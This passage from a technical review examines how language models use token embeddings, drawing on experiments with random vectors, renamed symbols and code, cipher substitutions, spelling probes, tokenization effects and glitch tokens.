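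These experiments support the claim that layers can build up meaning from vectors that have none, but not the stronger claim that meaning isn't a property of learned embeddings. Bochkov's own plots of Mistral Nemo's learned rows show numbers, professions and animals in loose groups, and the results at larger scale suggest that learned rows are useful. The models with binary codes also keep a learned output table, with about 100 million parameters in the larger models, so some token-specific knowledge could be stored there instead of in the layers.

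### Symbols whose names don't matter

In logic and programming, some names are arbitrary. Replacing x with y throughout a formula doesn't change its meaning, and logicians call the two versions alpha-equivalent. A standard model has to learn this separately for each name, because each name has its own row in the embedding matrix.

Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, gave interchangeable symbols vectors with two parts. The model learns the first part, which all these symbols share. The second part is random and changes at every training step, so the model can use it to tell symbols apart but can't learn anything about a particular name. The vocabulary can grow after training because a new symbol needs only a new random part.

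The team tested this on linear temporal logic, which describes how statements become true or false over time. A formula might require a to be true now and b to be true at the next step, and the model must write a sequence of states that satisfies it. Swapping a and b in both the formula and the answer leaves the answer correct.

To measure whether a model treats names as arbitrary, the team defined alpha-covariance. They take a set P of renamed versions of one problem, collect the model's answers and undo the renaming in each. If U is the set of different answers that remain, then

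alpha-covariance = 1 − (|U| − 1) / (|P| − 1)

For six renamings, one common answer gives 1, two different answers give 0.8, and six different answers give 0.

*Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) replaced the random vectors with a design that guarantees perfect alpha-covariance. Its symbol-invariant transformer processes a separate copy, or stream, of the input for each interchangeable symbol. In the stream for *a*, every occurrence of *a* has one special vector, and all other interchangeable symbols share a placeholder vector. The streams use the same weights and exchange information through averages. Renaming the symbols only changes the order of the streams, and an average doesn't depend on order, so the answer stays the same apart from the names.

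Both teams also trained models on data in which the symbols always first appear in the answer in the same order. An ordinary model can learn to rely on that order. The table shows results on normal test problems in temporal logic. Alpha-covariance is given for problems with five symbols.

| Model | Training data | Correct | Alpha-covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Normal | 98.2% | 91.8% |
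| Ordinary | Fixed order | 34.1% | 40.9% |
| Ordinary, random renaming during training | Fixed order | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Shared and random parts | Fixed order | 95.9% | 98.3% |
| Separate streams | Fixed order | 98.2% | 100% |

Random renaming during training worked about as well here as the new designs. The new designs had a clearer advantage on problems with more symbols than the training data had. After training on at most five symbols, the model with shared and random parts solved 90.8% of a test set with up to ten symbols, and the model with separate streams solved 90.5%. In propositional logic, which has no time steps, the newer design scored 95.1% against 77.7%.

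Alpha-covariance measures how consistent a model's answers are when symbols are renamed, so a model can score low while answering correctly. Işık and Li gave the propositional problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 99.7% of them but had an alpha-covariance of only 1.0% with five symbols. Many formulas have several correct solutions, and a model can give a different one after each renaming. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's reasoning depends on names.

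With a separate stream for each symbol, attention requires more computation as the number of symbols grows, which could make the method impractical for programs with hundreds of variables. The model also can't introduce a new variable, because it creates streams only for symbols in the input.

### From new models to trained ones

A model trained from scratch with random or binary vectors develops layers that can handle them, whereas a finished model's layers developed with learned embedding rows and may depend on information in those rows. RoBERTa, for example, had only partly recovered from random rows after 15 million tokens of further training. Bochkov's larger models worked with meaningless codes, but they trained on 100 billion predictions, over 6,000 times the amount of further training RoBERTa received. Their success doesn't imply that a trained model could adapt to the same codes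 quickly, or at all.

Experiments on a model without learned embedding rows also can't show where an ordinary model keeps its associations. A lexinvariant model has to keep everything it learns in its layers. Llama and Gemma could also use their embedding rows, and the EMBER experiments suggest that they do, at least to identify the topic.

Işık and Li came closest to closing this gap by converting trained logic models to their new design. They used the learned row for one symbol as the special vector and the row for another as the placeholder, kept all other weights and continued training. In temporal logic, accuracy on problems with up to five symbols went from 98.0% before the conversion to 94.8% after one pass through the data. The converted model also solved 92.4% of problems with up to ten symbols, which the original couldn't process. In propositional logic, accuracy fell from 95.6%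 to 87.5% and recovered to 90.6% after five passes.

So a small model trained on fixed vectors can lose the differences between its symbols and keep most of its ability. Those differences mattered little in the logic problems, which didn't depend on whether a symbol was called a or b. In ordinary text, names carry meaning. Işık and colleagues note that even variable names such as "electricity bill" and "water bill" do, although a program might treat them the same way. A model that treated " Paris" and " Rome" as interchangeable would have no basis for favouring " France" after either of them, unless the prompt supplied one.

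## Experiments that rename words in the text

A prompt can also give a familiar word a meaning that contradicts the one the model learned. The tokenizer and weights don't change, so the model still looks up the word's usual vector. Its layers then have to infer from the surrounding text that the usual meaning no longer applies.

### Swapped function names in Python

The programming language Python has built-in functions such as `len`, which returns the length of a list or string, and `print`, which displays something on the screen. A program can exchange the two names in a single line. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this to test whether language models follow a new definition. One of their examples begins like this:

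```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` measures length and `len` displays the result. The function should therefore continue with `len(print(x))`, although almost any ordinary program would use `print(len(x))` here.

The team built 1,000 problems of this kind from functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each function, they picked two built-in functions it used and added a line that swaps their names. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to two versions of the rest of the function: the original code, which is wrong after the swap, and the same code with the two names exchanged.

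They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and several of its successors, Salesforce's CodeGen, Meta's OPT and Google's FLAN-T5, ranging from 80 million to 175 billion parameters. Every model preferred the wrong version every time. In the OPT family and the GPT-3 models trained mainly on ordinary text, the larger models generally preferred it more strongly. But CodeGen models did about equally badly at every size, FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend, and the larger of two OpenAI models trained on code did better than the smaller one.

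The chat models of the time didn't give access to probabilities, so the team showed them both programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%. Guessing would have given 50%, so these models consistently favoured the familiar code despite the swap line. Hints over several rounds of dialogue didn't help GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

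The team took the test functions from popular public projects, so some of the models may have trained on them. That would make the wrong version even more familiar. When the team swapped less standard functions instead of built-in ones, four GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong version, but less strongly.

### Newer models on renamed code

Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that scaling alone would not give models an abstract understanding of code. Newer models do much better on renamed code, though on an easier task. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to predict the output of a Python program for a given input. The researchers renamed the program's own functions and variables consistently, so a model could always work out what a name stood for from the code.

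They tried four kinds of new names:

- numbered placeholders, such as `var1`
- long strings that are hard to tell apart
- terms from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers

The table shows the share of correct predictions on 96 solutions to programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, averaged over five attempts.

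| Names | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 80.2% |
| Placeholders | 75.5% | 94.5% | 98.6% | 65.3% |
| Hard to tell apart | 68.7% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 56.4% |
| Unrelated field | 72.1% | 89.7% | 98.6% | 63.9% |
| Misleading | 82.3% | 93.8% | 97.2% | 75.5% |

Misleading names lowered the score least, by 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 points for placeholders and 14.1 for strings that are hard to tell apart. On 37 longer programs from the ClassEval collection, the hard-to-distinguish strings lowered the score by about 9 points, while misleading names and placeholders each lowered it by about 4. So the models had more trouble keeping similar names apart than ignoring a false meaning, which is evidence that they did not mainly follow the names' old meanings.

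Familiar names also seem to help models recall memorized answers. To test this, Le and colleagues wrote new inputs for the same programs, with correct outputs that differed from the published ones. On the original LiveCodeBench code, GPT-4o still gave the published output in 13 cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 9. With misleading names, these numbers fell to 2 and 3. Part of the performance drop from renaming may therefore occur because the model can no longer recall the answer, not because the program is harder to understand.

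Names matter more when the task is to describe what a program is for. GPT-4o's score for summarizing ClassEval programs fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 when the team obscured the names, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognized one program as a version of Minesweeper from the original names, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line. These drops are weaker evidence of a failure, because the names contained information about the program's purpose that the rest of the code may not. A human programmer would probably also do worse without them.

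A model can also keep a false name in its output. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) studied how Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructs readable programs from deliberately obscured code, and found that wrong but plausible names stayed in the reconstructed code. This doesn't show that Claude misunderstood the code, since a model can follow a calculation correctly and still keep a bad name for it.

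### A 70-point drop that has little to do with names

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, report drops of up to 70 points after changes that leave a program's behaviour the same. The 70-point drop came from unrolling loops (writing out the last repetitions of a loop as separate lines of code), not from renaming. Işık and Li nevertheless cite this figure to motivate their design, which treats names as interchangeable.

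Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested renaming separately, by replacing names with random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`. Eight of their nine models did slightly or considerably better after the renaming. The table shows results for four of the nine models on 479 LiveCodeBench programs.

| Model | Original | Renamed | Loop unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 76.6% | 18.4% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 62.4% | 15.2% |
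| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 29.6% |

The gains more likely came from the scoring than from the random names, which are unlikely to give a model more information than real ones. The team made up to two altered versions of each program and counted the distinct programs a model got right, so a model may have had two chances at a renamed program and only one at the original.

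The results for unrolled loops also look odd. All nine models, from weak ones to nearly perfect ones, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score. Models of such different quality are unlikely to be equally bad at reading unrolled loops. Perhaps only about 30% of the programs contained a loop that the team's method could unroll, and all the others counted as wrong. In that case, most of the 70-point drop would come from the scoring rather than from the models' mistakes.

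Gemini 3 is the exception in the renaming tests. Its score also fell on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short functions, from 76.8% to 66.2%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 86.0% to 87.0%. But Gemini solved 14.4% of the CRUXEval programs only after renaming, which implies that it solved about 25% only before renaming. Because so many results changed in both directions, the cause may be unstable answers or the experiment's five-minute time limit rather than a dependence on names. This is a guess, though, and Gemini's large drop on LiveCodeBench may still reflect such a dependence.

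The results from Le's team and from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska show that a recent model can often follow a program whose names are meaningless or misleading. Neither team swapped the names of two built-in functions, so their results don't show whether current models would still fail the 2023 test.

### Learning a substitution from examples

In the Python swaps, the prompt gives the new meanings in one line, but in *ICL CIPHERS*, which compares fixed with random substitutes, a model has to infer the substitutions from solved examples.

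Suppose h(x) is the right answer for an ordinary text x, and c is the fixed substitution. The model receives x′ = c(x), and the right answer is

h(c⁻¹(x′))

where c⁻¹ turns the substitutes back into the original words. Under random substitution there is no c⁻¹, because the same substitute can stand for different words.

A model can get some answers right under either kind of substitution by recognizing a familiar task, such as judging reviews, and using the unchanged words. Both kinds leave the same words unchanged, so this should help about equally in both cases. The difference in accuracy should therefore reflect the effect of learning from the prompt.

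The table gives this difference in percentage points, with 20 solved examples in each prompt. SST-2 consists of film reviews.

| Test | Share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 60% | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| HellaSwag | 30% | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande | 10% | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

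The average difference is about 3.3 points. More examples helped Llama on Amazon reviews, where the difference grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 with 50. On HellaSwag it shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8. A version of Llama further trained to follow instructions scored higher overall, but the difference stayed about the same.

A model can learn from the prompt without deciphering it. If "today" replaces "love" throughout a set of reviews, the model may learn that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive without connecting the word to "love". This would explain why the most consistent gains were on the two sets of reviews, where a single word can often reveal the answer. It doesn't explain Qwen's 9.5-point gain on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose endings.

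The researchers also looked inside Llama for signs of deciphering. They replaced 30 common words and, at the position just before each replaced word, applied the output table to the hidden states of the intermediate layers to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. At first the original word ranked above its substitute. After several occurrences, the substitute ranked higher in the deeper layers. Random substitution produced no such trend.

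The researchers take this as a sign that Llama begins to understand the cipher. But Llama could have been copying the substitutes without recovering what they stood for. Language models also tend to predict words that have recently appeared in similar places, and only the fixed substitution repeats the same substitute.

### Option names against descriptions

Another experiment set a word's usual meaning against a written definition. Laya is a 421-million-parameter encoder, built on ModernBERT, that chooses between answers instead of writing text. A user supplies a text, a question and several options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. If the task is to send a customer's message to the right department, the options might be billing, technical and other. Laya places a marker token in front of each option, computes a score at each marker and turns the scores into probabilities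 with softmax.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, moved each option's name to the next option's description, so "billing" might label the description of technical problems. Because the descriptions state the rules, the correct option is still the one with the correct description. A model that chooses the option with the originally correct name is following the name rather than the description.

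The team tested this on 951 questions that another language model had written. They compared the released version of Laya with versions that they had trained further:

| Model | Correct, original names | Correct description, swapped names | Followed the name, swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Laya | 69.9% | 29.8% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4% | 33.1% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuned with randomized names | 87.5% | 82.0% | 10.9% |

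Ordinary fine-tuning improved Laya's accuracy on normal questions by more than 16 points but hardly changed which side the model chose in a conflict. After fine-tuning with randomized names, the model chose the correct description in 82.0% of cases, and its accuracy on the original questions was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

An accuracy test with normal names can't reveal this difference, because the name and the description lead to the same answer. The ordinary fine-tuned model lost only 2.6 points when Khan and colleagues deleted every description, and 1.2 points when they instead replaced the names with letters. Either source was nearly enough by itself, so ordinary training did little to make the model rely on the descriptions over the names.

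### Training with randomized names

For the version with randomized names, Khan and colleagues added altered copies of 30% of the multiple-choice training questions. In some copies, they replaced the names with letters, numbers or random three-letter strings. In others, they put the real names in front of the wrong descriptions, and the description determined the answer.

Only the misplaced names made much difference. A model trained with neutral replacements alone still followed the name in 51.6% of conflicts, compared with 6.8% for one trained with misplaced names alone. This makes sense because a neutral string trains a model to use the description when the name is uninformative, so the model can still rely on real names. Relying on a misplaced name leads to a wrong answer, so training reduces that reliance.

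The test moved names in the same way as some of the training examples, which could have made it too easy. When the team rearranged the names in a way that hadn't occurred in training, the model trained with both kinds of changes did even better, following the name in 2.6% of cases, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary fine-tuned model.

The effect carried over less well to new subjects. The team trained another pair of models without questions about hardware failures or sentiment, then tested both on those subjects. The model with randomized names followed the name in 27.3% of conflicts, and the other model did in 68.2%. On subjects they had been trained on, the figures were 9.2% and 53.7%.

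Khan and colleagues then examined how the names affect the decision. On a sample of 320 questions, the ordinary fine-tuned model followed the swapped name 66.9% of the time. When the team blocked attention from each marker to its option's name in four of the model's 28 layers, the rate fell to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names barely changed, at 90.0% with the block and 90.3% without it. Blocking attention from the markers to the question or the text had little effect.

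With the descriptions blocked, the models trained with randomized names followed the names in 56% to 58% of conflicts. So the training had not removed the influence of the names, but the descriptions normally had a stronger effect.

This evidence comes from testing one small encoder on artificial questions. A large generative model might handle a conflict between a name and its definition differently.

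### Why the failures don't show that embeddings are fixed

None of these tests edited an embedding row. In the Python example, GPT-3 received its usual vectors for `len` and `print`, but its layers did not correctly use the line that swapped the two functions. The result is about how a model uses context and can't show what would happen if someone changed the vectors.

Exchanging the rows for `len` and `print` in both the embedding table and the output table, including every spelling with its own token, would probably make GPT-3 give the right answer. By the permutation result, the edited model would assign `len(print(x))` the probability that the original model assigns `print(len(x))` when the two names are exchanged throughout the prompt. The original model strongly favors the familiar order even after a swap line, so the edited model should favor `len(print(x))`, which is correct here.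 But it would also favor that order in programs without a swap line, where it would be wrong, so the edit would change the model's associations for the two names without making it better at following a definition.

Renaming the two strings in the input and output would have the same effect without changing the weights. The EMBER edits did change embedding rows, and they also altered many answers about topics such as Harry Potter without adding a definition to the prompt.

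Training with randomized names is a less clear case, because fine-tuning may have changed some of Laya's embedding rows along with its other weights. Khan and colleagues tested this by copying half of the layers at a time from the model trained with randomized names into the ordinary fine-tuned model. Copying the first 14 layers reproduced 66% of the reduction in the model's tendency to follow names, and copying the last 14 reproduced 65%. In the pair of models trained without two of the subjects, the figures were 21% and 45%. The layers alone can therefore account for a good part of the change, because the names kept their vectors from the ordinary model.

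## Whether a token's vector carries its spelling

A language model's layers never receive letters, but trained models can often spell their tokens, and a simple classifier can predict some of that spelling from the embedding rows alone. If someone swaps "Paris" and "Rome" in the vocabulary, a typed "Rome" gets the vector trained for "Paris". The model will then favour P as the first letter of "Rome" only if it has learned how "Paris" is spelled.

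### How training puts letters into a row

Some training text, such as word lists, states spellings outright. Other clues are less direct. Kaushal and Mahowald suggested in 2022 that models learn spelling because it helps them relate different forms of a word. Spelling could help GPT-2 relate " dictionary" to " dictionaries", for example, because the first is a single token and the second is split into " diction" and "aries", so they have no token in common.

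The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that receives a token's vector and predicts whether the token contains a given letter. Researchers test it on tokens it wasn't trained on, so it can succeed only if the vectors of tokens containing "b", for instance, have something in common. Token length can mislead this test, because longer tokens contain more letters and a token's vector roughly indicates its length. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) therefore matched the lengths of tokens with and without each letter.

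Guessing scores 50% on the test. The probe scored 84.0% on the embedding rows of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 75.5% on GPT-2's and 67.1% on BERT's. Without length matching, these scores were 2 to 4 points higher.

To find out where this information comes from, Sato and Sasano trained small GPT-style models on altered text. In one version, they replaced each vocabulary entry with a fixed random string, so "she" always became "wij". In another, they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred. They trained models on each version, some with an ordinary tokenizer and some with whole words as tokens.

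| Training text | Ordinary tokenizer | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random strings | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When tokens are whole words, the fixed random strings only relabel the vocabulary before training, so the model's embedding rows contain nothing about the letters in the new names. With real English, the rows contain some information about spelling because words with similar spellings often have similar uses. For example, many adverbs end in "-ly", and "slip", "slide" and "slope" share both a beginning and part of their meaning. Removing grammatical endings such as "-s" and "-ed" from the training text lowered the probe's accuracy by 3.0 points.

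The 58.2% for random letters is more surprising, since that text has no spelling patterns until the tokenizer creates them. If the tokenizer's rule for joining "b" and "c" comes before its rule for joining "c" and "d", it might split " abcd" into " a" and "bcd". With the opposite order, it would produce " ab" and "cd". So the letters inside a token affect which tokens can appear next to it, and the model learns these patterns as it learns to predict the next token. Sato and Sasano confirmed this using an artificial tokenizer with randomly ordered merge rules. The probe scored 62.4% on random letters, but only 50.1% after they replaced each token with a random one of the same length.

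English spelling adds further patterns when a tokenizer splits words, because some letter sequences are much more common than others. With a tokenizer that cuts words every three letters, the probe scored 80.3% on pieces from later in a word but 50.1% on pieces from the beginning. Sato and Sasano attribute the difference to the letters that come before a later piece. The 50.1% is still hard to explain, because the letters after a piece should also provide clues, and the probe scored 61.2% on whole words.

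### Letters in the row and letters in the layers

Spelling a token takes much more than knowing that it contains a "b". In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) showed four models three examples of words written with spaces between the letters, then asked them to spell another token the same way. The test tokens were all lowercase and had at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of them perfectly, and Amber, an open model with a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86% perfectly.

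The team then trained probes to predict the letter at each position in a token from its embedding row. For Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later position. For Amber, even the first letter was hard to predict. The models themselves were much more accurate than the probes on later letters, so their layers must contribute substantially to identifying them.

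The accuracy of probes on the hidden states rose sharply about 45% of the way through Llama's layers and was nearly perfect towards the end. High accuracy in the last layers is expected, because the model is about to output the letter. These probes also had an easier task than the ones on the rows, because by the time the model has to produce the "k" in "token", it has already written "t o", and the hidden state can reflect that. The results therefore show where the answer becomes readable, which may not be where the model stores the spelling.

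A model could spell a token even if the token's row didn't contain readable letters. Every row identifies its token, so the layers could learn the spelling as a fact about that token, much as the EMBER experiments suggest they do with facts about Harry Potter.

Developers can also give a model the letters directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds vectors for the first 16 bytes of a token's string to the token's ordinary embedding. Models with 40 million to 800 million parameters improved consistently over a well-tuned baseline, on standard benchmarks as well as spelling, which suggests that learning spelling from context alone is inefficient. If someone relabelled a token in such a model and the program recomputed the byte vectors, those vectors would match the new string while the ordinary embedding still matched the old one.

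### Spelling a word and using its spelling

*CUTE*, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether models can use what they know about spelling. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024), in *CUTE*, included three groups of tasks:

- composition, such as spelling a word, putting its letters back together or deciding whether it contains a given letter
- similarity, where the model chooses which of two words is closer to a third in spelling or in meaning
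- manipulation, where the model inserts, deletes, substitutes or swaps letters

Most tasks also have a version that uses words in a sentence instead of letters in a word. If a model can delete a word from a sentence but not a letter from a word, it can probably follow the instruction but lacks information about spelling.

The team tested models with 7 billion to 132 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Cohere's Command R+, on common words, which should be the easiest. The models spelled words very well, but did much worse when asked whether a word contained a given letter. When asked to judge similarity of meaning, all but one chose correctly 76% to 93% of the time. When asked to judge similarity of spelling, only Command R+ and the Llama 3 models clearly did better than guessing. Command R+ deleted letters correctly in 72% of cases, but scored 72.8 points lower on inserting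 letters than on inserting words.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three somewhat newer models on *CUTE*. Qwen2.5 7B scored 70.0% overall, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0%, and OLMo 2 7B scored 55.3%. These are small models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the largest models of 2026 can do. But by then even a model with 7 billion parameters could pass most of these tests.

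### Words that share a token

When a word has no token of its own, the model starts from the embedding rows of its pieces. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, used Chinese characters to test whether these pieces distort the meaning of the whole. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and a tokenizer may split it into two or three tokens that mean nothing to a reader. Many characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning, such as the "grass" radical in the characters for "tea" and "stem". Characters with the same radical often begin with the same token, but there are enough exceptions to separate the effect of a shared radical from that of a shared token.

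GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rated how similar pairs of characters were in meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. In another test, they chose which of five characters didn't belong with the others. The table shows the estimated effect of sharing a first token.

| Model | Similarity rating | Probability of being the odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.59 | −29.4 points |
| GPT-4o | +0.26 | −45.5 points |
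| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.74 | −42.5 points |

These estimates account for shared radicals and for similarity in meaning, as measured by FastText, an older program that builds word vectors from the contexts in which words occur. So a shared token made characters seem more similar than their radicals and FastText similarity would predict. Because GPT-4o and Llama have single tokens for most common characters, their tests contained fewer and rarer characters than GPT-4's. A model that has learned little about a character may rely more on its pieces, so the differences between the models may come from the characters tested.

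Haslett argues that larger vocabularies don't solve the problem, because a single token completely hides a character's parts. When two characters shared a radical, GPT-4 gave the right answer with an average probability of 98.6% if each had three tokens, and 21.9% if each had one. However, most of the three-token characters that shared a radical also shared their first token, so GPT-4 could have answered correctly by matching tokens, without having learned anything about radicals.

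Haslett found a smaller effect in 12 European languages. The models were asked to pick the odd one out of five words with the same suffix. In four of the words, the suffix was a separate token, such as "ing". In the fifth, it was part of a longer token, as in "whimpering", which ends with "pering" in GPT-4's tokenizer. GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the fifth word 34% of the time and Llama 26%, compared with about 20% when it ended in the same token as the others. The effect was significant in English for all three models, so it isn't limited to languages with little training data.

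Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, compared word pairs in 17 languages other than English. Some pairs shared a token, as the French words "aspirine" and "morphine" share "ine". The models' similarity judgments agreed less with FastText when the words shared a token, which should not happen if the models judged similarity by meaning alone. The correlation fell from .220 to .054 for GPT-4o's similarity ratings, from .381 to .264 for its odd-one-out choices, and from .259 to .135 for the similarity of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states.

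A correlation can also fall because one group of pairs varies less than the other, so these numbers don't measure how much a shared token adds. The direction of the effect is clearer among pairs that FastText rated as dissimilar, which both models treated as more similar if they shared a token. Human reading shows a somewhat similar effect. In the same data, people recognized a word faster after reading one that ended in the same token, and the benefit was larger than for other shared endings.

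Relabelling wouldn't remove these effects. If someone renamed the token "ine", the two French words would still have one row in common.

### The same word in different tokens

Conversely, a string can stay the same while its tokens change. A program can bypass the canonical tokenization and send " cat" to the model as " c" and "at", or letter by letter. Each split selects different rows of the embedding matrix.

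Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks with the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They split the text either randomly into smaller pieces than usual or into single characters. The table shows the average share of performance that each model kept, and its accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Model | Kept, random split | Kept, characters | MMLU, normal → characters | GSM8K, normal → characters |
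|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 93.4% | 90.8% | 71.7% → 64.4% | 87.3% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 87.7% | 79.4% | 68.2% → 44.2% | 82.0% → 66.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.5% → 30.4% | 73.9% → 38.1% |

The averages overstate how well the weaker models do because they include correct guesses. OLMo kept 51% of its MMLU score with single characters, but that score, 30.4%, is only about 5 points above chance. Qwen's result is still remarkable, because the model answered almost as well as before on sequences its tokenizer would never normally produce for ordinary English text.

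An unusual split can even improve accuracy. When text was split into single characters, Llama's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Llama's tokenizer normally groups the digits of long numbers in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. But splitting text into single characters lowered Llama's *CUTE* score by 15.3 points, perhaps because many of its tasks are about whole words.

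Zheng and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to handle prompts split into characters during instruction tuning. Base models answered such prompts with near-gibberish, such as "I aam glade tio hear" in reply to a request for a recipe. The first stage of instruction tuning largely fixed this. In an experiment with a one-billion-parameter Llama, the tuning worked only when the training data consisted of real instructions and responses, with markers separating the two.

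However, the base models could already recognize the words. When asked to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Neither could reliably distinguish an odd split from a real misspelling, scoring 48.2% and 55.8% against 50% for guessing. Both versions probably treat the text as full of typos. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in normal English whatever the request looks like. So instruction tuning seems to teach a model how to respond to such text, and the ability to recognize the words seems to come from earlier training.

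Yang and colleagues (2026) later found attention heads in early layers that combine a word's single characters into a hidden state much like the one for its normal token. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found that models handle different splits fairly consistently in English, but less so in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Splitting a word differently also avoids its own embedding row, which can help with glitch tokens, which were too rare in training to get a useful vector. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) report in *The Tokens Remember* that a factual edit made under the canonical tokenization may not hold under another split.

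### Testing a relabelled token

Relabelling a token changes neither its row nor the layers, so the model keeps its knowledge of how the old string was spelled. A reader can check this on an open model such as Llama 3 8B without training anything:

1. Choose a few hundred lowercase words that each have a single token with a leading space. Pair words of equal length that differ at every position, such as "garden" and "simple".
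2. Exchange the two strings of each pair in the vocabulary and leave the weights alone.
3. Give the model three examples of spelled-out words that aren't on the list, then ask it to spell the words that are.
4. Compare each answer with both the old string and the new one.

Typing "simple" should now produce "g a r d e n", since single letters keep their own tokens. By the permutation result, the model should give the old spelling exactly as often as the original model spelled those words correctly, which for Llama 3 was about 94% of the time on Hiraoka and Inui's tokens. If the model often gave the new spelling, the exchange must have failed, for instance because the program was still using the old vocabulary.

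The architecture isn't enough to predict what happens if the relabelled model then trains on text that uses the new strings. One way to find out is to train a first-letter probe on the rows of words that aren't on the list, and apply it to the exchanged rows at intervals during the further training. If the model began to spell "simple" correctly while the probe still predicted "g" from its row, the layers would have learned the new spelling before the row lost the old one.

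## What released models and replaced vocabularies show

Relabelling gives a new string to a well-trained vector. Some strings in released models, called glitch tokens, have their own ID but a vector that training hardly changed. Developers also sometimes replace much of a finished model's vocabulary, which gives thousands of strings new embedding rows at once. Nobody designed either as an experiment on token vectors, but both show what happens in a working model when a string and a trained vector don't match.

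### How a string gets an ID without a trained vector

Developers often build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another, so a string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get a vocabulary entry but almost absent from the model's training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for such entries in more than twenty models. The text used to train the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a family of code models, is public, so they could trace some entries to a single document. One file, which contained a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect, put the names of Swiss German dialects in the vocabulary. Merge rules also leave fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer builds " TheNitromeFan" from shorter pieces, and one of these, " TheNitrome", keeps its own entry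 although it rarely occurs alone.

Several models share a vocabulary but learned from different text, which makes for a useful comparison. Land and Bartolo tested just under 1,000 suspicious entries in each of these models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 |
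| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 |

GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the same text collection that was used to build their tokenizer, and they have very few glitch tokens. OLMo uses almost the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has more than ten times as many. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The string and its ID are the same in all three models, so the difference must come from what each model learned.

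### Finding glitch tokens in the tables

In an untied model, the input row of a token that never occurs in training stays close to its small random starting values. If the developers use weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, the row shrinks. An unusually short input row therefore suggests that the token never occurred in training.

Output rows change even when their tokens never occur, because softmax uses all of them at every step. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, one training step changes the output row of every wrong token j by

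−η pⱼ h

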